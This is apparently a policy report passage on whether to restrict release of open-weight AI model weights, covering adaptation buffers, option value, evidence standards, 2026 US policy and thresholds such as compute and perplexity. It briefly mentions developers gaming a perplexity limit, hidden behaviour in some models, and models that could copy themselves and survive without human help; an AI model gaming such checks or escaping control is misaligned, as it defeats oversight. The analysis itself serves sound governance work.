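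### The lag as time to prepare

During the lag, defenders can see what a capability does before everyone can download it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued that society should put more effort into adapting to AI, alongside efforts to modify what AI systems can do.

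Toner argues that a government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the few companies able to build it, but that stopping novices from making smallpox means controlling a fixed level of ability, which gets cheaper to reproduce every year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives some support for this. On a test of advanced science questions, the price of using a model fell about 31-fold a year at the highest performance level, but only 1.7-fold a year at the lowest. These figures don't include the cost of training a model, which Toner's argument also concerns.

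A permanent ban would thus have to cover more and more people and ever smaller computers. Toner compares it to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that nuclear controls, though very costly, were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. AI has no comparable ingredient that stays scarce for a given level of ability.

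Toner supports limited restrictions that delay open release, and better forecasting so that preparation can begin earlier. Defenders could use the extra time to strengthen the networks of power and water companies, screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment and build systems that detect outbreaks. She describes these measures as a sketch, since she isn't a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

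How much a buffer achieves depends on how fast defenders work. Commey's model assumes that defenders finish putting protection in place at a constant average rate. If the average time is m months and the buffer lasts τ months, the share who finish in time is:

share protected = 1 − e^(−τ/m)

The table applies this formula to UK AISI's current range and to the top of its 2025 range. The average times are illustrative.

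| Average time to put protection in place | 4-month buffer | 7-month buffer | 10-month buffer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 74% | 90% | 96% |
| 6 months | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| 12 months | 28% | 44% | 57% |

Doubling the speed at which defenders work protects as many of them as doubling the buffer, because only the ratio of the buffer to the time they need matters. But the buffer is shorter for anyone who faces a state or criminal group that gets the closed model early, for example by stealing it, and for defenders who cannot use the closed model themselves. Commey warns that the lag between releases, the time an attacker needs to find a substitute, and the time a defender needs to deploy protection are separate quantities, and that only the first has been measured.

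The buffer after Mythos Preview helped organisations find more flaws. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Part of the increase may reflect Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits for using its models, because earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if used as heavily. The figures also don't measure how many fixes were installed.

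Critics doubt that defenders can keep up. Papadatos told The Next Web that a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware group, which can change its tactics in a week. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had already caught up with closed ones, so it was too late to keep these capabilities from attackers. That was premature for the most advanced attacks, since CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models, but GLM-5.3 made his argument much stronger two months later.

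Some of Toner's readers asked why, if adaptation is too slow, we shouldn't slow AI development as well. One also worried that a society that lets capabilities spread may be unable to change course later. Toner says that several new threats arriving within a few years could overwhelm an adaptation strategy, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because people would already have the weights.

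The problem is probably worse in biology. A software company can release a fix within days, but developing a vaccine or building the capacity to produce it quickly may take years. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for models able to help novices make known pathogens had already begun. With open models less than a year behind closed ones, preparations that take several years have to start well before any closed model has the capability.

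## Deciding whether to restrict now or wait for evidence

In arguments about open weights, "waiting for evidence" can mean opposite things. A developer that waits holds the weights back until it knows more, so it can still either publish or withhold them. A government that waits usually lets developers keep publishing in the meantime, which gives up the option of withholding those weights.

### What an open choice is worth

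Economists worked out the logic of such decisions in the 1970s by studying land development. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered a natural area that someone wants to develop. Nobody can undo the development, and people will later know more about what the area is worth intact. A planner who compares only the average costs and benefits will develop too readily, because preservation also lets the planner choose development later, after learning more. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the irreversibility effect. The effect applies even to a planner who doesn't mind taking risks.

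To illustrate this effect, suppose publishing a model's weights would bring benefits of 10 in each of two periods, beyond those of a hosted service. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing the weights, either now or one period later, would cause a total harm of 150.

release now = 10 + 10 − (10% × 150) = 5

Never releasing is worth 0, so a developer that considers only these two choices will publish. Suppose the developer can also hold the model back for one period and run a test that always distinguishes a safe model from a dangerous one. If it waits, the developer loses the first period's benefit and then publishes only if the model is safe.

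wait for the test = 90% × 10 = 9

Waiting is better by 4. The developer gives up an average of 9, from a 90% chance of one period's benefit of 10, but avoids an average loss of 13, from a 10% chance of losing 130 (the harm of 150 minus two periods' benefits). Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value for what the chance to learn adds to the value of waiting. Here it is 9, the full value of waiting. Without the test, publishing in the second period would be worth 10 − 15, or −5, so a developer that had waited would never publish and would gain nothing.

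Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one wrongly flags 10% of safe models, the safe ones contribute 90% × 90% × 10, or 8.1. A dangerous model that passes causes a net loss of 140, which is the harm minus one period's benefit.

wait for the test = 8.1 − (10% × 140 × share of dangerous models missed)

This exceeds 5 only if the test misses fewer than about 22% of dangerous models, so it has to catch about 78%.

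That is a demanding standard for biology. Laboratory trials usually accept a false-alarm rate of about 5%, which lowers the required detection rate to 75%. If a doubling of novices' odds of success counts as dangerous, Hong and colleagues' trial falls far short, with a detection rate of 36%. If only a tripling counts, it falls just short, at 73%. With these stakes, a developer should not hold a model back just to run another trial of the same size. A larger trial or several kinds of evidence together might justify the delay.

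### When waiting stops paying

The table adds one complication at a time to the example. Apart from the first row, the test is perfect.

| Complication | Value of waiting | Better than releasing now if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test misses some dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones | 8.1 − 14 × share missed | It catches more than 78% |
| The evidence may never arrive | 9 × chance that it arrives | The chance is above 56% |
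| The restriction may stay even if the model proves safe | 9 × chance that it ends on time | The chance is above 56% |
| A rival may publish an equivalent in the second period | 9 − 14 × chance of that | The chance is below 29% |

If the developer learns nothing by waiting, waiting is worth 0, and the developer has lost the 5 it could have had. This can easily happen, for example if a developer holds a model back for six months and nobody runs a new trial or builds a harder benchmark in that time. A plan to wait should therefore name the test, who will run it and when the result is due.

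The third row matters more to governments than to developers. A company can reverse its own decision in a day, but repealing a law takes another law, and by then some firms may be earning money from the restriction. A 50% chance that the restriction outlasts its purpose lowers the value of waiting to 4.5, just below the value of immediate release. A restriction that expires unless renewed would be less likely to outlast its purpose.

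Rivals are the most serious complication, because they can cause the harm the developer was trying to avoid. If a rival publishes an equivalent model in the second period without testing it, the public gets one period's benefit and the full risk, for a total of −5. A developer close to its competitors will often face a chance of this well above 29%. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for the worst case before publishing it, but according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. If the rival's model comes out on the same day, holding back makes almost no difference.

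A delay can still help if defenders use it to prepare. Suppose preparing during the first period could halve the harm. A rival's release would then be worth 10 − 7.5, or 2.5, and waiting would be better if the chance of such a release was below about 62%.

Small flaws can also combine to make waiting the worse choice. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models with the same 10% false-alarm rate, the result has an 80% chance of arriving on time, and there is a 15% chance that a rival publishes. Each figure is within its limit in the table, but together, if they are independent, they reduce the value of waiting to 3.8, so the developer should publish.

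The size of the harm can outweigh all of this. If a dangerous model would do harm of 300 instead of 150, releasing now is worth −10. Holding back is then better even if waiting produces no new evidence, and a rival changes the answer only if it has more than about a 66% chance of publishing. Option value is a good reason to delay when a release looks mildly worthwhile and a test could change that. It matters little when a release already looks bad on average or is almost certainly harmless.

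### NTIA's advice to monitor and be ready

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open weights. The telecommunications agency NTIA published the resulting *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024. The report concluded that the evidence did not show that restrictions were warranted, but did not rule out a future need for them. Its *Recommendations* chapter advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds and act when the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

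The best argument for this policy is that publication produces knowledge. NTIA warned that a ban would limit evidence gathering and make it harder for researchers and regulators to learn about the technology. In the two-period example, releasing now would be better than waiting for a perfect test if the lessons of a release were worth more than 4. That is plausible for a weak model, since people learn how misusers behave at little risk. It becomes less plausible as models get more dangerous, because those lessons may come from a disaster.

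The policy also depends on early warning from closed models. NTIA called the lag between closed and open-weight models the "policymaking runway" and noted that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model.

The report admits two things that weaken the case for waiting. The government did not then have the capacity to monitor many of the risks and respond to them, and evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. The government would still have time to act if that model were closed, but if it were open-weight, the evidence would come too late for that model and for anything people build from it. NTIA's policy preserves the option to restrict future models, but the government loses that option for each model whose weights are published.

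The events of 2026 were a fair test of the advice. The early warning came in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The White House ordered a testing framework in June and finished it in early August. That same month, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. The government had about four months to respond and spent most of that time designing a procedure. Even if it had moved faster, it could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing, and NTIA had said that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

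Evidence of misuse is also emerging, but it is hard to interpret. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. It cited public reports that the attacker had used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The incident is a reason to take the threat seriously, but it does not by itself establish marginal risk, because the attacker might have succeeded with another model or with none.

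### Who has to prove what

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce at lower cost by other means. The commentary points out that banks, DNA suppliers and security companies can all block misuse at later stages, so the model's own safeguards are not the only defence. It also argues that precaution favours companies that control access to their models, because they can comply with licensing and liability rules much more easily than companies that have given the weights away. A vague rule may therefore end open development near the frontier without forbidding it, which would leave everyone else dependent on a few companies for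 an essential technology.

These are serious drawbacks, and a decision-maker should weigh them. The argument about evidence is weaker. AI Frontiers objects to restrictions based on low-confidence projections, because it treats confidence as a third component of risk, beside the probability and size of the harm. But someone who must decide today should treat a 10% chance of danger as a 10% chance, even if the estimate rests on little evidence. Having little evidence does make it more valuable to learn more, which favours testing models before publication.

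The demand for confident evidence makes more sense as a limit on government power. Anyone can produce an alarming estimate, and a government that could restrict a technology based on one could restrict almost anything, so a public rule needs stronger evidence than a company's decision about its own model.

One premise of the commentary, in August 2025, was that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Hong and colleagues' trial is consistent with that for novices in a biology laboratory, but the premise no longer holds for hacking, since GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six consecutive versions of Firefox.

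Özcan and colleagues would reverse the burden of proof, so that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. The developer knows the model best and gains from the release, so it makes sense to ask it to pay for the testing. If governments had to prove danger instead, a developer would have a reason not to look for it. But current tests cannot establish safety, so the rule, read strictly, would block every capable model, including harmless ones. In the example, this would forfeit the 5 that immediate release is worth.

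In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticize the demand for evidence on different grounds. They agree that good policy needs evidence, but argue that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of some risks. Companies choose what to disclose, and harms that are new or hard to measure leave less evidence than familiar ones. The paper cites the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, in which industries called for more research to delay regulation. This history is a good reason to ask who benefits from a call to wait, though those who benefit may still be right. The paper's main proposal is that the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce evidence, by making risks easier to identify and study.

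The two sides are closer on that point than their titles suggest. AI Frontiers would accept, if necessary, a duty to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and document the decision. So both could support compulsory testing. They would still disagree about whether to restrict by default when the tests are inconclusive, which is most of the time with present methods.

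The International AI Safety Report's discussion of the "evidence dilemma" also leaves open what to do when a test is inconclusive. Its first edition, in 2025, described two ways in which companies and governments were trying to ease the dilemma. Some set measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears, so a dangerous model can still be released after an inconclusive test. Others require developers to show evidence of safety before release, which can lead to restrictions on a safe model if the test is inconclusive.

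Using the same default for all misuse is probably a mistake. In the example, if testing cannot help, a possible harm of 150 favours release and one of 300 favours restriction. Biological misuse is closer to the larger figure because its rare worst cases could be extremely harmful, so there is a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the publisher once a model might plausibly give amateurs substantial help. Most individual cyberattacks do far less damage, and people can learn from them without waiting for a catastrophe, so it is more reasonable to ask for evidence of harm before restricting a model for its hacking skill.

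### Restricting harmless models as a precedent

Some people favour restricting open-weight models before they are dangerous, so that governments and companies will be used to doing it when it matters. The American experience with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE gives this view some support. The House Committee on Homeland Security recalls that a congressional committee warned about the equipment in 2012. American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Nobody could run such a programme for a model that people have copied, renamed and built into other products. However, the equipment was already under suspicion in 2012, so the episode supports acting on a warning but is little evidence about whether to restrict harmless models for practice.

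In the two-period example, restricting a harmless model for both periods loses 20, while stopping a dangerous successor saves 130. The precedent is therefore worth setting only if it raises the chance of stopping the successor by more than about 15 percentage points. This assumes people already know the successor will be dangerous. If the successor has only a 10% chance of being dangerous, even a precedent that guaranteed a correct decision would save 13 on average, less than the 20 lost. It could be worth setting only if it influenced decisions about several later models or if the possible harm were much larger.

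Greenblatt's objection in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* is mainly political. Open weights are popular, so opposing them means a hard fight for a demand that the campaigners may not fully believe in. A win would be questionable and have limited effect. He also thought it somewhat unlikely that large companies or governments would want to publish the models he considers clearly too dangerous. Those are models that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, or copy themselves and survive without human help. He is less certain about models that could significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons, but he worries about them too.

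Greenblatt allows that a company might underestimate what its model can do, or have commercial reasons to publish a dangerous one. GLM-5.3 makes both more credible, because Z.ai did not intend the model to get so much better at building exploits and published the weights anyway. The model is well short of the level Greenblatt considers clearly dangerous, so his guess may still prove right, but it is not safe to rely on companies to stop by themselves.

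One reader of Greenblatt's post replied that some people should call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that they have credibility after things go wrong. This is a good reason to issue warnings and predictions early, and Greenblatt is sympathetic to people who simply say what they think is unacceptably dangerous. But people can give warnings without anyone having to withhold a harmless model, and false alarms would damage the credibility that early warnings are meant to build.

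One much less burdensome precedent would be for every developer of a leading model to routinely spend two weeks on outside tests before publishing it. The loss from delaying a harmless model might then be 1 instead of 20. The tests would be worthwhile even if they raised the chance of stopping a known dangerous successor by only one percentage point. They would also produce evidence, which a blanket restriction would not.

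### US federal policy in late 2026

The United States has no blanket ban on open-weight models, but its policy is unsettled and partly secret. President Trump set out the basis for that policy on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the order asks companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The review is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

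Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a different power, export control (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is now voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but these events support its reading, at least for closed models.

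The framework that the White House finished in August covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, not open-weight models, according to people who described it to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). Within days, WIRED reported that the administration would add open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Whether it has added them is unclear. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September, and in mid-October Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the things the public did not know.

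An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), defends the exemption on the grounds that closed and open models have different lifecycles and security properties, so a single checkpoint for both would create paperwork without equal protection. The models do differ, but that is a reason to check open-weight models before publication, because no later check can prevent the weights from spreading. Given this option value, a government with limited testing capacity should prioritize open-weight models near the danger level, although it can do so only where developers cooperate or the law compels them.

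Adding open models at "frontier level" might not close the gap either, because the frontier moves and open-weight models have usually trailed it by some months. An open model could have every capability that alarmed the White House in April and still not count as frontier by the time its developer published it. A threshold set at a fixed level of capability would avoid this problem.

Federal action on Chinese models has been indirect. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee added recommendations in November, including ones on building an American alternative, finding out which models are running in the United States and setting "durable rules". The committees' concerns go beyond misuse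 to economic dependence and hidden behaviour in Chinese models. A restriction designed to address those other concerns might do little about misuse, since procurement rules would not stop a criminal from getting the weights.

On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they lower costs across many sectors, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026). The trade group represents software companies, many of which save money by using these models.

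The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. Any restriction, including one on an open-weight model, would require disclosure and court review, and Congress might be able to override it. The think tank mainly worries about abuse, such as a president blocking one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own. The same safeguards would also make a mistaken restriction easier to undo, which is one of the conditions for waiting to be worthwhile in the two-period example.

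## Setting the threshold for stronger restrictions

Anyone with the power to restrict models needs a rule for when to use it. A threshold is a level of capability or risk at which stronger restrictions apply. It should be fixed in advance because a developer with a finished model and a rival close behind has a strong incentive to decide that the model is safe enough. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks. Each company could choose what its thresholds would measure.

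### What a threshold can measure

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training, is the easiest thing to measure. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer then has stricter duties. Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the figure with a common rule of thumb:

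training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens (words and pieces of words) takes about 1.02 × 10^25 operations to train, just over the EU's threshold. The developer can calculate this before training starts, well before anyone can test the finished model.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, though. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that laws on advanced AI largely assume that more capable models come from larger pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were already improving models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering. Z.ai, for example, made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, so the two models share the same pretraining. A limit on pretraining compute could not have separated them, although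 GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on building exploits. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer testing.

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as build a working exploit in a given share of attempts. It is more directly tied to the danger, and testers can check before release whether a model meets it. But harm also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how well others could defend themselves, and a threshold based on capability alone leaves out both.

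A risk threshold limits the harm itself, measured by both likelihood and severity. For example, a rule might forbid any release that adds more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a set amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death from any one plant is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

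A threshold for AI should not copy these numbers, because it has to limit total deaths as well as the risk to each person. A nuclear plant mainly endangers the people around it, but a pandemic endangers everyone, and a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for everyone on Earth would mean about 800,000 deaths a year. Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year from open models that help amateurs make bioweapons is a risk of about one in 80,000 per person, which is not clearly unacceptable by the nuclear standard.

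Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that has stated how much harm it will accept will find it harder to justify accepting more, and that it can still change its safety measures as better ones appear. However, risk estimates are unreliable, and a company that needs a low estimate to release its product has an incentive to produce one. They therefore recommend defining a risk threshold, using it to help set a capability threshold, and relying mainly on the capability threshold for decisions. This is sensible for biology, where estimates of the harm differ more than tenfold. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

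A threshold can also be set on marginal risk, by comparing a model with those already released.

| Measure | When it becomes available | What it leaves out | Best use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods and later training | Choosing which models to test |
| Capability | After testing | Number of misusers, strength of defences | Triggering a restriction |
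| Estimated risk | After testing and modelling | Little in principle, but the estimates are unreliable | Deciding where to put the capability trigger |
| Marginal risk | After comparison with substitutes | The total from many releases | Judging a single release |

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The calculation uses the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

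log-perplexity = average of −log(probability of the actual next token)

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

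Pachocki aims to pace the development of the most advanced models and was not proposing a rule for releasing weights. But perplexity is also attractive for such a rule because, if a developer publishes its base model (the model after pretraining), anyone can measure the model's perplexity without biologists, simulated networks or the developer's help.

Scores from different companies are not yet comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the −log terms add up to 140 for each. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 200, their scores are 1.4 and 0.7. A third party could solve this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens.

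A harder problem to solve is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool. But he objected to basing a limit on it because it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they learn from rewards for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the further argument that a limit would encourage companies to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

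Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game the measure. In their extreme example, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any limit. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

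OpenAI's models support the objection about later training. According to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, although they came out almost three years apart (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the general capability of open-weight reasoning models rises about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as it does at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held in general, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

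Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit, because they want AI progress to slow and think an imperfect standard could be improved. But they worry that companies would build up unused advances, which could leak or allow very fast growth once someone abandoned the limit. For misuse of open-weight models, perplexity has the same weakness as compute, since neither could have distinguished GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2. Perplexity could help regulators choose which models to test, but it should not trigger a restriction by itself.

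### The break-even probability

Suppose testers cannot tell whether a model is dangerous. The decision-maker then has to know how likely danger must be before withholding the weights is worthwhile. Let B be the yearly benefit of open weights over hosted access, H the yearly harm if the model is dangerous, and s the share of that harm that substitutes would cause anyway. If the chance that the model is dangerous is p, publishing brings a benefit of B and an average added harm of p(1 − s)H. These are equal when p is:

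p* = B / ((1 − s)H)

If the chance of danger is higher than p*, restriction is better on average.

Greenblatt estimated the harm from open models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Nobody has a comparable estimate of B. The table assumes B is $50 billion, or about 0.05% of the world's economic output.

| Yearly harm if dangerous (H) | No substitutes (s = 0) | Substitutes cause half the harm | Substitutes cause 90% |
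| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 billion | 50% | 100% | Never restrict |
| $200 billion | 25% | 50% | Never restrict |
| $500 billion | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 10% | 50% |

"Never restrict" means that withholding the weights would prevent less harm than the benefit it gives up, even if the model were certainly dangerous.

The benefit is as uncertain as the harm. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found open-source software would add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. The gain from open weights over a hosted service is surely much smaller. But if it were even a twentieth as large, B would be roughly $110 billion, and every percentage in the table would more than double. If hosted models instead served nearly everyone equally well, B might be only $5 billion. With no substitutes, p* would then run from 5% down to 0.5%.

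A decision-maker with a rough estimate of p can use the formula to find how large the harm would have to be to justify withholding a model's weights. If p is 35%, the figure Greenblatt gave for o3, and B is $50 billion, withholding the weights of such a model would be worthwhile if the harm prevented exceeded about $143 billion a year. If p is 10%, the harm would have to exceed $500 billion a year.

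The formula leaves out what the decision-maker could learn by waiting, so p* should be lower when a delay would allow a useful test. It also treats s as fixed, but s is low for the first open model with a given capability and rises sharply when another developer publishes an equivalent. For building exploits, s is already high because GLM-5.3 is public, and B includes the benefit of defenders finding and fixing flaws. The case for restricting another model of the same strength is therefore weak, whether or not GLM-5.3 should have been published.

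### From a probability to a test result

Testers cannot measure p* directly, so they need a score or success rate at which they report a model as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues suggest modelling the steps from a capability to harm, then finding the capability level at which expected harm reaches the limit.

Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism makes a rough version of this possible. He valued the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year if AI raised the share of science graduates able to produce influenza by ten percentage points and helped them plan attacks. Assuming for simplicity that harm rises in proportion to that share, a five-point rise would cancel out a benefit of $50 billion. This uses his median result; the average is probably about four times as high, so a rise of about 1.2 points would be enough.

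Such small changes are very hard to detect. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which had 153 people altogether, had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise of about five points. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 500 people in each group to raise that chance to 80%, and more than 7,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise of 1.2 points.

A threshold for biological misuse based only on a statistically significant result in a laboratory trial would let through models whose expected harm exceeds their benefit. Developers can also use benchmark scores and progress on intermediate steps, which need fewer participants or none. They still need to decide in advance what to do when the combined evidence is inconclusive.

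### How much evidence to require

An evidence standard sets how sure a decision-maker must be, before acting, that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. Two companies with the same threshold can make opposite decisions about the same model if their evidence standards differ.

Anthropic used a cautious standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model could do this, but it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the possibility. At the other extreme, a government might wait for demonstrated harm, such as an attack that clearly depended on an open model.

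The break-even probability, p*, helps decision-makers choose between these standards. If p* is 5%, they should act on a small chance of danger, so "cannot rule out" is about the right standard. If p* is 50%, the evidence should show that danger is more likely than not. Waiting for demonstrated harm makes sense only when p* is close to 100%, for example because substitutes would cause most of the harm anyway.

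Anthropic's standard may not be right for open weights. If its concern about Opus 4 was a false alarm, the main downside was extra safeguards on a model people could still use. The equivalent step for an open-weight model is to withhold the weights, which gives up all of B. A missed danger is also worse with open weights, because nobody can add safeguards after release.

Taken literally, a "cannot rule out" threshold would also cover almost every leading open-weight model. In 2025, Greenblatt doubted that anyone could confidently rule out substantial help from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison have since outscored experts on practical questions about dangerous pathogens. Those models are already public, so withholding a similar one would achieve little.

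A threshold based on demonstrated harm can be met only after a model's weights are published, and even then the evidence may be as unclear as it was after the breaches at South Korean banks.

A decision-maker can avoid both extremes by stating a probability and updating it. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model doubles novices' odds of success in the laboratory. They run a trial like Hong and colleagues', with a 36% chance of detecting this and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the trial finds no significant effect, the chance of danger becomes:

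(20% × 64%) / (20% × 64% + 80% × 95%) ≈ 14%

If p* is 10%, the model should still be withheld after this apparently reassuring result. A significant effect would raise the chance of danger to about 64%, which would justify restriction even if p* were 50%.

Anthropic has also relied on a forecast to declare a threshold met, in this case for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model itself had not met the threshold.

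The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. A forecast like this can be a good reason to start preparing a restriction, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a model that does not yet have the capability.

### Allowing for weak tests and slow rules

If a government sets its trigger exactly at the level where a model becomes dangerous, it will probably act too late. Testers may underestimate the model, and other models will improve while officials write the rule. A simple correction is:

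trigger = danger level − what testers miss − monthly growth × months needed to act

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on ExploitBench, which tests building exploits for a browser engine. Testers typically get scores 10 points lower than a determined attacker would get from the same model, open models gain 3 points a month, and a rule takes four months to put in place. The trigger should then be 60 − 10 − (3 × 4), or 38%.

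Real test errors and jumps in scores can be much larger. The wrong settings in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3 lowered the model's score by about 48 points, more than any reasonable margin would have covered. Z.ai's models gained 30 points in about two months. If that pace continued for four months, the formula would give a trigger of −10%, so a government that waited for any open model to show this ability would already be too late.

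Governments can gain time by also watching closed models. They could start writing the rule when a closed model reaches the danger level, then apply it to open-weight models as they approach it. In recent tests of hacking ability, open-weight models took about four to seven months to catch up. That may be just long enough for a rule that takes four months, but it is too short for most laws, so a government that needs new legislation would have to start before any closed model reached the danger level.

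Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, whose developers can reduce some of the risk through monitoring and restricted access. They do not say how much lower. They also want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning.

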